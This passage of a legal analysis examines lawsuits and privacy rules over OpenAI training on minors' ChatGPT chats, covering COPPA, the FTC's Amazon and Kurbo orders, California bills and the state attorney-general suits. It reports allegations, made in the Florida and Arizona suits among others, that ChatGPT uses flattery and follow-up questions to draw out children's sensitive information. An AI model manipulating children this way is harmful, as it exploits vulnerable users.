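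### The demand for a share of OpenAI

The plaintiffs support their demand for equity in OpenAI, or the cash value of that equity, by comparing their data to stolen grapes. They write that when someone steals grapes and makes wine, courts have compensated the victim for "the value of the wine, not the grapes."

Courts sometimes order a wrongdoer to give up profits that far exceed the victim's loss, but usually only when the wrongdoer knew the taking was wrongful. Someone who took another person's grapes by honest mistake and made wine from them would normally owe only the price of the grapes. The plaintiffs chose a contract theory that does not require them to prove what OpenAI knew, but they may have to prove it anyway to recover OpenAI's profits.

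Since they want awards in proportion to tokens, their formula for one child amounts to this:

award = company value × share of that value due to the class's data × (child's tokens ÷ class's tokens)

The complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $1 trillion. Suppose that the value is exactly $1 trillion, that 0.1% of it comes from the class's data, and that a child supplied 200,000 of the class's 2 trillion tokens. The class would receive $1 billion. The child supplied one ten-millionth of the tokens, so she would get $100. (Apart from the company's value, these numbers are invented.)

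OpenAI's investors regularly value the company. OpenAI can count a child's tokens from its logs and could estimate the class's total, although false ages would make that harder. But nobody has supplied a figure for the 0.1% or a method for finding one, and the award depends on it completely.

| Share of OpenAI's value due to the class's data | Total for the class | Award for a child with 200,000 tokens |
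|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 million | $1 |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $10 |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $100 |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1,000 |

OpenAI would argue for a very low share, since its value also comes from its researchers, computers, brand, paying customers and all its other training data. In principle, it could train one model with the minors' chats and another without them to compare them. This would be expensive, and someone would still have to estimate the dollar value of a small difference in quality.

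A court could avoid the problem by asking what OpenAI would have paid for similar conversations. If the price were $10 per million tokens, which is also an invented figure, the child's 200,000 tokens would be worth $2 and the whole class's tokens about $20 million.

Counting tokens would also give a boy who pastes long history essays into ChatGPT far more than a girl who types a single sentence about an eating disorder, though the lawsuit is mostly about disclosures like hers.

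## Privacy rules and enforcement orders on training with children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, is the federal law that best fits the Hawaii daughter's situation, but her family can't sue under it. It requires certain online services to get a parent's permission before they collect or use personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule and enforces it. COPPA doesn't cover her 16-year-old brother, though Congress has considered bills that would extend similar protection to teenagers his age.

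State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents, under a section of the law titled *Actions by States* (U.S. Code, 2023). Families have to rely on state law instead. In *Jones v. Google*, children alleged that Google had tracked them on YouTube without their parents' consent. Google argued that COPPA blocked their claims because it overrides state liability that is "inconsistent" with it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2022 (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Holds COPPA Does Not Preempt Consistent State Law Claims*, 2023). When Google asked for a rehearing, the court requested the FTC's view, and the agency filed a brief supporting the ruling (FTC, 2023).

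The Hawaii family could therefore try a state-law claim based on a COPPA violation, but that claim would cover only class members who were under 13, unlike their contract theory. If OpenAI argues that COPPA leaves teenagers to decide for themselves, the family can point to a 2014 brief in which the FTC told the Ninth Circuit that COPPA does not override state protections for teenagers.

### When COPPA covers a chatbot

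COPPA applies to services directed to children under 13 and to general-audience services whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting or maintaining a child's personal information.

To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, use of animated characters, advertising and evidence about its audience. ChatGPT writes code and explains tax forms, and OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13, so the FTC would probably treat it as a general-audience service. Homework help alone is unlikely to change this, because the FTC says in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that content suitable for children does not by itself make a service child-directed.

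If the FTC found that part of ChatGPT targeted children, OpenAI would have to determine users' ages before collecting their data there, or treat them all as children. It would have to ask about age in a neutral way that does not "encourage visitors to falsify age information." A sign-up page that asks users to confirm they are at least 13 might fail that test.

COPPA generally exempts nonprofits, so the OpenAI Foundation might claim an exemption, but the group's for-profit companies could not.

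### Whether OpenAI knew the daughter was 12

The COPPA rule doesn't define actual knowledge. The FTC's guide for businesses, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, says that a service has actual knowledge when it asks for a user's age and the answer shows that the user is under 13. "Otherwise collecting" such information also triggers COPPA. An older edition adds that a question about a child's school grade may be enough, but that general-audience sites have no duty to investigate their visitors' ages.

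The daughter's two alleged statements that she was 12 fit the words "otherwise collecting" well, because OpenAI received and presumably stored them. OpenAI could reply that a company doesn't know everything in its users' messages. The FTC gives this view some support in its guidance on forums, which says a company may have actual knowledge of a child's announced age if it monitors posts, if a responsible employee sees the post, or if someone reports it. Perhaps no employee ever saw the daughter's messages. But ChatGPT used her age in composing its answer, while a forum only displays a post.

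Courts have rarely had to decide whether a chatbot's use of a fact counts as its operator's knowledge. The family's case would be stronger if ChatGPT had asked how old she was, since that would closely match the FTC's description of a service that asks for an age and gets one. It would also help if ChatGPT had saved her age to memory, because OpenAI would then have had it in a record attached to her account as well as in the chat.

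Her sign-up probably doesn't show that OpenAI knew she was under 13. If she gave a false birth date, it would have told OpenAI she was at least 13. In that case, OpenAI would have known her age, at the earliest, when she first told ChatGPT that she was 12. From then on, COPPA would probably cover the selfies OpenAI already held as well as new ones, because the rule applies to information a company is "maintaining".

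### What a parent would have to agree to

A photo of a child is personal information under the rule even without a name. A question about acne is personal information if the company combines it with an identifier, such as the email address on the child's account. OpenAI might argue that a chat stops being personal information once the company removes the link to the account. That argument could help OpenAI defend later training on the chat, but it would not excuse a failure to get consent before collecting the chat.

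The rule's definition of collecting includes "prompting, or encouraging a child to submit personal information online." ChatGPT's follow-up questions could easily count as prompting or encouraging, but this makes little difference because the definition also covers information that a child volunteers.

If COPPA applied, OpenAI would have to notify the mother about its practices and get her consent by a method reasonably designed to confirm that she was the parent. The FTC's approved methods include:

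- a signed form
- a payment card transaction that notifies the account holder
- a phone or video call with trained staff
- a government ID, which the company checks and then deletes
- questions too difficult for a child of 12 to answer

A company that doesn't disclose children's data can also use email or text messages if it takes a further step, such as sending the parent a later confirmation. The "Continue" button meets none of these standards. OpenAI's system for linking accounts probably wouldn't meet them either, because it doesn't check that the adult is the child's parent and is used only after the child has an account.

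### What the 2025 amendments say about AI

The FTC published its latest amendments to the rule on April 22, 2025. They took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. The daughter used ChatGPT both before and after that deadline, but the requirement to get a parent's consent before using a child's data was in force the whole time. It dates from the original rule, which took effect in 2000.

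The text of the amended rule doesn't mention AI, but the FTC's explanation of the rule discusses AI training in a passage about companies that give children's data to third parties. A parent must be able to let a service collect and use a child's data without also letting it disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The FTC says disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral and therefore need separate consent.

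A homework app that wants to send children's essays to an AI company for training needs a parent's permission to collect the essays and a separate permission to send them. If the parent agrees only to collection, the app must still let the child use it.

OpenAI doesn't necessarily disclose ChatGPT conversations to anyone when it trains its own models on them. A company still needs verifiable parental consent before "any collection, use, or disclosure" of a child's personal information, but the rule gives parents a separate choice only about disclosure. If OpenAI opened ChatGPT to 12-year-olds, it could apparently ask parents for one permission covering both the service and its own training. A parent could later refuse further use of the data, but in most circumstances OpenAI could then close the child's account.

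Parents therefore have less control over a company's own training than headlines about the amendments might suggest. Another clause prevents a service from requiring more information than an activity reasonably needs. That clause limits what the company collects, so a parent would have difficulty using it to challenge training on a question the child needed to ask anyway.

Outside contractors are harder to classify. The FTC does not treat a firm as a third party if it only supports a service's internal operations, which include analyzing how the service functions. A contractor who scores ChatGPT's answers to find faults might qualify for this exemption. If OpenAI then trains on the scores, the exemption is much less certain, because training is not on the FTC's list of internal operations.

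The amendments also prohibit companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. The FTC had proposed to forbid keeping it for any "secondary purpose", and an advertising trade group asked whether this would include improving a product. The agency dropped the phrase. It said a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, if its public notice lists each one with the business need and a deadline for deletion. A company could therefore probably keep a child's chats for a limited period to train its models, if a parent had agreed.

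It is less clear what happens to the model when the deadline arrives. The rule defines deletion as removing information so that a company does not maintain it "in retrievable form" and can't retrieve it in the normal course of business. For most chats that appear once in the training data, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the model contains nothing retrievable. The argument would be weaker for a phone number that researchers could extract. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) points out that the FTC didn't explain how its deletion rules apply to training data, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training. The FTC also didn't say whether the consent requirement covers training on data collected before the amendments took effect.

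The FTC also considered restricting some of the ways companies use children's data to encourage them to keep using a service. Most commenters on the proposal opposed it, partly because it could have blocked useful homework reminders. The agency dropped the proposal as too broad, but said it might still act against harmful designs under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. COPPA therefore doesn't prohibit flattery or follow-up questions, even if they lead a child to reveal more.

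The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. If a company unlawfully collected data from 10,000 children, and a court counted each child as one violation, the maximum would be about $531 million. The FTC has settled its two most relevant cases for far less.

### Alexa and the models Amazon could keep

In May 2023, the federal government accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely and failing to delete data when parents asked. The FTC explained in a post for businesses that children's speech patterns differ markedly from adults', which made the recordings useful for AI.

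Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, according to the Justice Department, which filed the case for the FTC. Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, said COPPA doesn't allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms."

The settlement was milder than that statement. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required Amazon to find children's profiles unused for 18 months and delete their personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child started using the profile again. Amazon also had to honor parents' deletion requests. After deleting a child's information, Amazon could not use it to create or improve a "Data Product", which the order defines to include "any model, derived data, or other tool" developed with that information.

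But the order expressly lets Amazon keep using any Data Product it created before the deletion. If Amazon trained a model on a girl's recording in March and deleted the recording in June, it could keep the model but couldn't use the recording to train another. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Law360's *Judge Approves $25 Million Settlement Of FTC’s Child Privacy Claims Against Amazon* (2023) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2023.

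A similar order would require OpenAI to delete the daughter's chats and exclude them from future training, but OpenAI could keep every model it had already trained on them. This would still improve on OpenAI's ordinary deletion process, which lets the company keep some chats after unlinking them from the user's account.

The Amazon case applies only partly to ChatGPT. The order covers profiles that Amazon knew belonged to children, so knowledge of age was not the obstacle it would be in a case against OpenAI. The allegations were mainly that Amazon kept data too long and broke promises to delete it, while the Hawaii family says OpenAI never had a parent's permission.

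### Kurbo and the order to destroy models

The FTC's case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo is closer to the Hawaii daughter's case. The companies offered children as young as eight a weight-loss app that recorded their food, activity and weight. According to the FTC, the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of users signed up this way and later changed the birth dates on their profiles to show they were younger. The companies let them keep using the app until FTC staff intervened.

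The companies settled for $1.5 million, and a court approved the order on March 3, 2022. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), the order gave the companies 30 days to destroy the personal information from accounts for which they lacked a parent's consent. It also barred them from keeping children's data for more than a year after a child last recorded food, weight or activity.

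They also had 90 days to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with children's personal information from the Kurbo program, and had to confirm under penalty of perjury that they had done so. Lawyers often call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company loses what it built from the data as well as the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies Kurbo as the first COPPA case in which the FTC used it. The FTC had already used it against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, in 2019 and Everalbum, a photo app company, in 2021.

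The order may have had a smaller effect in practice. A legal analysis on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms, if any, it covered. A weight-loss app might have used children's data in a small program for recommending meals, which a company could rebuild fairly cheaply.

The daughter's allegations resemble the Kurbo case in that she was under 13, asked about her weight, and revealed her real age after apparently signing up with a false one. But WW and Kurbo had designed their app for children, so the FTC did not need to rely on actual knowledge alone. A changed birth date on a profile is also much easier for a company to find than a sentence in a conversation.

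Read literally, "in whole or in part" would cover an OpenAI model if even one unlawfully collected chat had gone into its training. Destroying a model over one chat would be far out of proportion to the harm when hundreds of millions of people use it. Both orders were also settlements, so no judge decided after a contested hearing whether COPPA requires a company to destroy its models. OpenAI would have strong reasons to contest such a demand.

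If OpenAI had used children's chats only in post-training, a court could choose an intermediate remedy and order it to repeat that stage without those chats. That would leave open what to do about newer models trained on text the old model had generated, which the Kurbo wording doesn't clearly cover.

Based on these precedents, an order to delete children's chats and keep them out of future training seems quite plausible if the government proved a COPPA violation, but an order to destroy ChatGPT's main models seems unlikely. The Hawaii family reportedly hasn't asked for either order.

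In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about their chatbots, including how they enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### California's rules and proposals

California has no law in force that specifically requires a parent's consent before a company trains its own AI model on a minor's chats. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute, requires businesses to get permission before selling the data of children under 16 or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising. Children aged 13 to 15 can give this permission themselves, and younger children need a parent to give it. The son would be too old for this protection, and in any case the statute protects only California residents, so it does not cover the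 two Hawaii children.

The statute defines knowledge more broadly than COPPA does, treating a business that "willfully disregards the consumer's age" as knowing it. If that test applied to the daughter's case, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the fact that no employee had read her messages.

A 2024 amendment addresses trained models more directly by specifying that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information." A Californian could use this to argue that a right to delete personal information extends to a model that reproduces it. The amendment would be less useful if a chat influenced the model but the model couldn't reproduce any of it.

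Lawmakers and advocacy groups have proposed stronger rules, as the table shows.

| Measure | What it says about minors' data or chatbots | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Requires permission to sell the data of users known to be under 16 | In force |
| AB 2013 | Requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| SB 243 | Requires break reminders and other safeguards for minors using companion chatbots | In force since January 1, 2026 |
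| AB 1949 | Would have required permission to use the data of people known to be under 18 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AB 1064 | In an early version, would have required a parent's consent to train on a child's data | Vetoed in October 2025, after amendments |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Would restrict the sale of minors' data without a parent's consent | Announced as a ballot proposal in January 2026 |

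Under AB 2013, a developer must state "whether the datasets include personal information." That disclosure could confirm that OpenAI trains on personal data in general. The law doesn't require a separate figure for children, so the disclosure wouldn't help a family find out about one child's chats.

AB 1949 would have gone furthest toward solving the problem in the Hawaii case, because it covered a company's own use of data and everyone under 18. But it would have let teenagers give permission themselves, so the son's click might have been enough if OpenAI had asked him clearly about training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he worried about making businesses distinguish adults from minors when they collect data.

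As introduced, AB 1064 directly regulated training, but legislators had shifted its focus by the time it reached Newsom. The final version would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying this restriction was so broad that it might amount to banning minors from using such products. His veto is therefore weak evidence that he opposed requiring parental consent for training.

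Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had supported AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure on AI and children, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. In January 2026 they combined their efforts in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Its backers promoted age checks, parental controls, independent safety audits, a ban on advertising targeted at children, and limits on selling minors' data without a parent's consent.

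A limit on sales would do little to address the Hawaii family's complaint, which is about training. OpenAI's support for the ballot proposal shows that it accepted the principle of parental consent for some uses of teenagers' data. But that support creates no legal duty, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as an admission about how OpenAI handled chats in 2026.

### The Italian case

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, before any of these California proposals, citing the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI restored the service in late April after adding an age screen and giving people more ways to object to the use of their data. That month it also introduced its first setting that let users turn off training on their chats.

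Europe's General Data Protection Regulation differs from COPPA. It requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, but consent is only one of several. A company may also rely on its "legitimate interests" if they outweigh the effect on the people concerned, with particular weight given to children. OpenAI could therefore lawfully train on some people's data without asking them first, but it would have to identify its legal ground and explain the use.

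In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data before identifying a proper legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had failed to report a data breach. It also found that OpenAI had no adequate system for checking ages, which exposed children under 13 to unsuitable answers. It ordered the company to run a six-month public campaign explaining how ChatGPT collects and uses data for training. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

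A court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision in March 2026, so the decision no longer supports a claim that OpenAI's early training was unlawful, even in Italy. But the annulment doesn't establish that the training was lawful. The Garante had also examined ChatGPT's practices around its launch, years before the Hawaii children opened their accounts, and it applied a law that doesn't cover those children.

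## The state lawsuits over children's ChatGPT data

Nine states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT: Florida on June 1, 2026, and eight others on October 14, the day after the Hawaii family filed its class action. Most of their allegations concern physical harm, such as ChatGPT encouraging suicide or helping users plan violence. Bernard and Hendrix call the collection and use of children's data the states' "secondary claim". Florida clearly alleges that OpenAI trains on users' conversations, with no exception for children. It is less clear whether any of the other eight does.

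### What Florida alleges about children's data

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants. It alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT, but gives no source for the figure.

Florida alleges that OpenAI collects sensitive information about people's health, finances, relationships and children, often because ChatGPT asks for it. The state says that ChatGPT saves what users write partly "to better train the chatbot", and that the default setting allows this however sensitive the conversation is. OpenAI's help pages support Florida's claim about the default setting.

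The state also argues that OpenAI made ChatGPT friendly and talkative to obtain more training data and sell more subscriptions. The Hawaii plaintiffs made a similar argument four months later. Florida cites no internal document showing that OpenAI designed these features to obtain training data. Except where it relies on OpenAI's public statements, it makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believed them but had no first-hand knowledge when it sued.

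To show that teenagers confide in chatbots, Florida cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 24% of adolescent users had shared personal or private information with AI. It also cites a Florida Atlantic University study in which chatbots had asked roughly 32% of teenage users for personal information that made them uncomfortable. Neither figure is specific to ChatGPT or measures what companies did with the information.

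The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* summarises the problem as data collection "without meaningful parental oversight". The state objects that OpenAI doesn't require children to link their accounts to a parent's, and that parents can't ask to see what their children have told ChatGPT. It also says the free version has no age check at all. That seems overstated, because OpenAI had announced age prediction more than four months earlier. The complaint doesn't mention that announcement.

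### The two counts that rely on the data

Two of Florida's ten counts deal most directly with children's data. Both rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer protection law.

In one claim, Florida accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by hiding several dangers to children, including the risk that ChatGPT would ask them for sensitive personal information. This claim does not depend on what OpenAI did with the answers.

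The other relies on COPPA, the federal law on data from children under 13. Violating certain other consumer protection rules also violates Florida's act. The state therefore argues that OpenAI broke Florida law by collecting children's data without the notice and parental consent that COPPA requires. The state could have sued under COPPA directly, but it expressly gave up any federal claim.

In this count, Florida describes a child who uses ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI allegedly starts collecting her data to improve the product as soon as she types, before she or her parents have seen any terms. If she later creates an account, ChatGPT's memory starts storing details about her. The state says all of this happens "regardless of a user's age", and that the data includes children's ages, locations, recordings and health information.

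This is the closest Florida comes to alleging that OpenAI trained on children's conversations in particular. The count refers to "improving" ChatGPT, which can mean more than training, but Florida says elsewhere in the complaint that conversations supply training data. The complaint doesn't identify any child whose chat was included in a training set.

Florida's harder problem is that COPPA requires actual knowledge. Florida argues that widespread reporting on children's use of ChatGPT gave OpenAI this knowledge, and cites a study in which 20% of preteens used AI chatbots. But a company can know that many of its users are children without knowing which ones. For example, when a child uses ChatGPT without an account, OpenAI has no parent's consent, but it also has no birth date showing that she is a child.

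The Hawaii daughter's alleged statements that she was 12 are better evidence of knowledge than anything in Florida's count. Florida could look for similar messages from its own residents in discovery, since among tens of thousands of young children, some have almost certainly told ChatGPT their age.

### The order Florida wants

Florida asks the court to forbid OpenAI from collecting or processing data from children under 13 unless it first:

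- tells parents in writing what it collects, how it uses the data and when it discloses it
- obtains verifiable parental consent
- lets parents review the data and refuse any further use of it
- stops making children give more information than they need to give to use ChatGPT
- sets up reasonable procedures to keep the data secure and confidential

*Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the parents' right to refuse as a choice to opt out. The summary refers to "minors'" data, but the proposed order covers only children under 13, so it would not apply to a 16-year-old like the Hawaii son.

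For younger children, the order would require OpenAI to get a parent's permission before training on their chats, and the parent could later withdraw that permission. However, Florida doesn't specifically ask the court to make OpenAI delete chats it already has or models already trained on them.

The proposed wording also contains no exception for children whose age OpenAI doesn't know. If a 12-year-old entered a false birth date, OpenAI would apparently violate the order by storing her first message. To comply reliably, the company would have to check everyone's age much more strictly, perhaps by asking adults for identification. A judge might limit the order to users OpenAI knows are children, which would match COPPA but leave out many of the children Florida is worried about.

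Letting parents review the data would also conflict with OpenAI's current practice of keeping linked parents from reading a teenager's chats. OpenAI's reason for that practice is much stronger for a 16-year-old than for a 9-year-old.

Florida also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the state's act, a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court found violations involving 20,000 children and counted one for each child, the maximum would be $200 million. (The 20,000 is only an illustration.)

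### Eight separate suits with much of the same text

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their suits in eight state courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Arizona is the only one of the eight with a Democratic attorney general.

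*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) links the suits to Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The states are using a similar legal theory, that a company misled the public about how safe its product was for children.

The attorneys general are suing separately in the hope of trying their cases before local juries, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association. He describes their shared evidence, which includes chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, as limited for now. An allegation made in eight complaints may therefore have no more evidence behind it than if one state had made it.

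The suits differ more in their legal claims than in their factual allegations. Bernard and Hendrix say the eight states accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and of failing to take suitable steps to find out which users are children. Only some of the states bring a separate privacy claim based on these allegations.

| State | Main claim about minors' data | Does it allege training on conversations? |
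|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without notice or parental consent, partly to improve ChatGPT | Yes |
| Montana | OpenAI took minors' data and precise locations without consent, and used manipulative design | Unclear |
| Arkansas | OpenAI broke a state law on collecting, using and keeping children's and teenagers' data | Unclear |
| Arizona | No separate privacy count; the closest counts concern false safety claims, hidden design features and weak age checks | Unclear |
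| Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent | Unclear |

It is unclear whether any of the eight suits alleges that OpenAI trained its models on children's data. Neither Bernard and Hendrix nor Zweifel-Keegan mentions such an allegation, but "using" children's data could easily include training. It could also mean only that ChatGPT remembers what a child said. Because the complaints share so much text, a training allegation in one would probably appear in several others.

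Arizona's lawsuit describes OpenAI's data practices, but its five counts don't challenge them. According to Zweifel-Keegan, one count accuses OpenAI of hiding its use of flattery and humanlike behavior to make users dependent. A court could rule for Arizona on that count without deciding whether OpenAI needed permission to collect chats.

Arkansas relies partly on its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, which took effect on July 1, 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI collected minors' information for targeted advertising, as well as information "not consistent with the context" of the service. The advertising allegation conflicts with OpenAI's privacy policy, which rules out targeted ads for users the company knows are under 18.

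The point about context could be more useful for challenging training. A girl who asks why her skin is breaking out expects an answer, and probably doesn't expect her question to help build a product. OpenAI could reply that its policies tell users about training, so training is part of the service they accepted. Either way, Arkansas would have trouble applying the new law to chats that OpenAI collected and used before July.

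### Montana's privacy claim

Montana's attorney general sued partly under the Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act, a general privacy law that families can't enforce themselves. Privado's *US Privacy Laws* explains that the legislature revised the act in 2025 through Senate Bill 297, which put a stronger focus on minors. The changes took effect on October 1, 2025, about a year before the lawsuit.

Montana alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise location data without consent. The state also accuses the company of using "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make.

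The act is unusually well suited to challenging a setting that is on by default. It generally requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, which includes precise location and information revealing a health condition. Consent means a clear affirmative act, and accepting broad terms of use is not enough. A teenager who clicked "Continue" and never opened the settings would therefore not have consented to the processing of her sensitive data. The Hawaii family has to rely on an untested reading of California contract law to reach a similar result.

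Processing includes using data as well as collecting it, so Montana could argue that OpenAI needs consent to train on a teenager's message about her anorexia. But the reported claim is about taking the data. A teenager's message about her chemistry homework would probably not be sensitive, though the act also treats data from a known child under 13 as sensitive.

The claim about manipulative design relies on the rules for minors. According to Montana's complaint, which Zweifel-Keegan quotes, a company needs consent before it uses a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" the time a minor spends on its service. A parent must consent for a child, but a teenager can consent alone.

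The design claim could be easier to prove than the Hawaii family's allegation that ChatGPT drew out secrets. OpenAI can measure how long minors keep chatting with and without follow-up questions, and it may already have run such experiments. Montana would have a strong argument if the feature made conversations 30% longer, but it would have trouble defending the word "significantly" if the increase were only 1%.

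OpenAI may also find it harder to say it didn't know users' ages. Montana's protections for minors cover everyone under 18 and apply when a company knows or willfully disregards that a user is a minor. If OpenAI's age prediction had moved a Montana girl to the teen version of ChatGPT, the company could hardly claim not to know she was a minor.

The eight states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and orders that could stop some advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards. Deleting the data wouldn't affect models that OpenAI had already trained on the chats, unless the order also covered models, as the Kurbo order did.

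### Why a state has less to prove

An attorney general sues in the state's name, under laws that authorize the state to protect the public, so a judge doesn't have to approve a class or decide whether two children are typical of millions. Florida can also apply its own law to its residents, while the Hawaii plaintiffs want California's contract rules to apply to teenagers across the country.

Arbitration is unlikely to stop the states either, because they never agreed to ChatGPT's terms. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement didn't bind a federal agency suing the worker's employer, because the agency hadn't signed it. The same reasoning generally applies to state attorneys general. It therefore hardly matters here whether the terms are void for minors, a question central to the Hawaii case.

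The evidence a state needs about children's chats depends on its legal claim. Florida defines deception as a statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while hiding a serious risk, Florida could rely on the advertisement and evidence of the risk, without needing to produce any child's conversation.

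The COPPA-based count requires more. Florida must show that OpenAI collected personal information from children under 13, knew it was doing so, and lacked their parents' consent. Evidence about particular children would help prove these points and count violations for penalties. Florida still wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI trained its models on the data, because collecting it without consent would be enough.

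A state could therefore win without the public ever learning whether OpenAI trained on children's chats. That question would matter if a state demanded the profits OpenAI made from the data or asked a court to do something about existing models.

States have a better chance of finding out, because attorneys general can demand records before they sue. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers how OpenAI handles consumer and health data and how ChatGPT treats minors. Such a request could produce the training records that the Hawaii family lacks, although investigators often keep what they receive confidential. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC also reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI in October, including details of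 its privacy policies.

### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections", which it said many other AI products lack. It mentioned parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in its models, and acknowledged that no system is perfect. It also said states should adopt policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company".

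OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, had used almost the same words about industry-wide policies in a September reply to Florida, quoted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). A spokesperson says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) that OpenAI is cooperating with the wider investigation and takes the states' concerns seriously.

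None of these statements is about training. Parental controls are a partial answer because a linked parent can use them to turn training off. But they are designed for teenagers, and Florida's COPPA-based count is about younger children, whom OpenAI says it doesn't allow on ChatGPT. OpenAI's comparison with competitors may be fair for safety features, but it is doubtful for training, because Microsoft's stated policy on minors' data was stricter in 2025.

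### What the courts have done so far

OpenAI first tried to move Florida's case to federal court. By mid-July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

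*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026), published on September 10, reports the federal judge's ruling that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. Florida's decision to base its state claims on COPPA's rules, without suing under COPPA, had kept the case out of federal court.

The judge also rejected an argument called complete preemption, under which a federal law replaces state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides Florida's claim, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI violated COPPA or trained on children's chats.

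On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). That goes much further than the order Florida requested in June, which would let children under 13 use ChatGPT with a parent's consent. The injunction would stop OpenAI from collecting new chats from Florida's minors, if OpenAI could identify them, but it would also take a homework tool away from teenagers whose parents approve of it. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

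OpenAI could try to move the October suits to federal court too, where judges can combine similar cases from several states for pretrial work. The Florida ruling doesn't bind federal judges elsewhere, but it is a bad sign for OpenAI. Montana's privacy claim depends even less on federal law. OpenAI can't use the federal law that lets defendants move many large class actions out of state courts, because the Supreme Court held in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014) that that law doesn't cover a suit in which a state is the only plaintiff.

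State courts can't combine cases across state lines, so Bernard and Hendrix expect nine of them to consider many of the same claims at the same time. The courts could reach different answers about nearly identical text. OpenAI would then face different rules for teenagers in Montana and Idaho, unless it applied the strictest ones everywhere or settled with all the states together, as companies often do.

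## Private class actions over trackers, outside reviewers and earlier training claims

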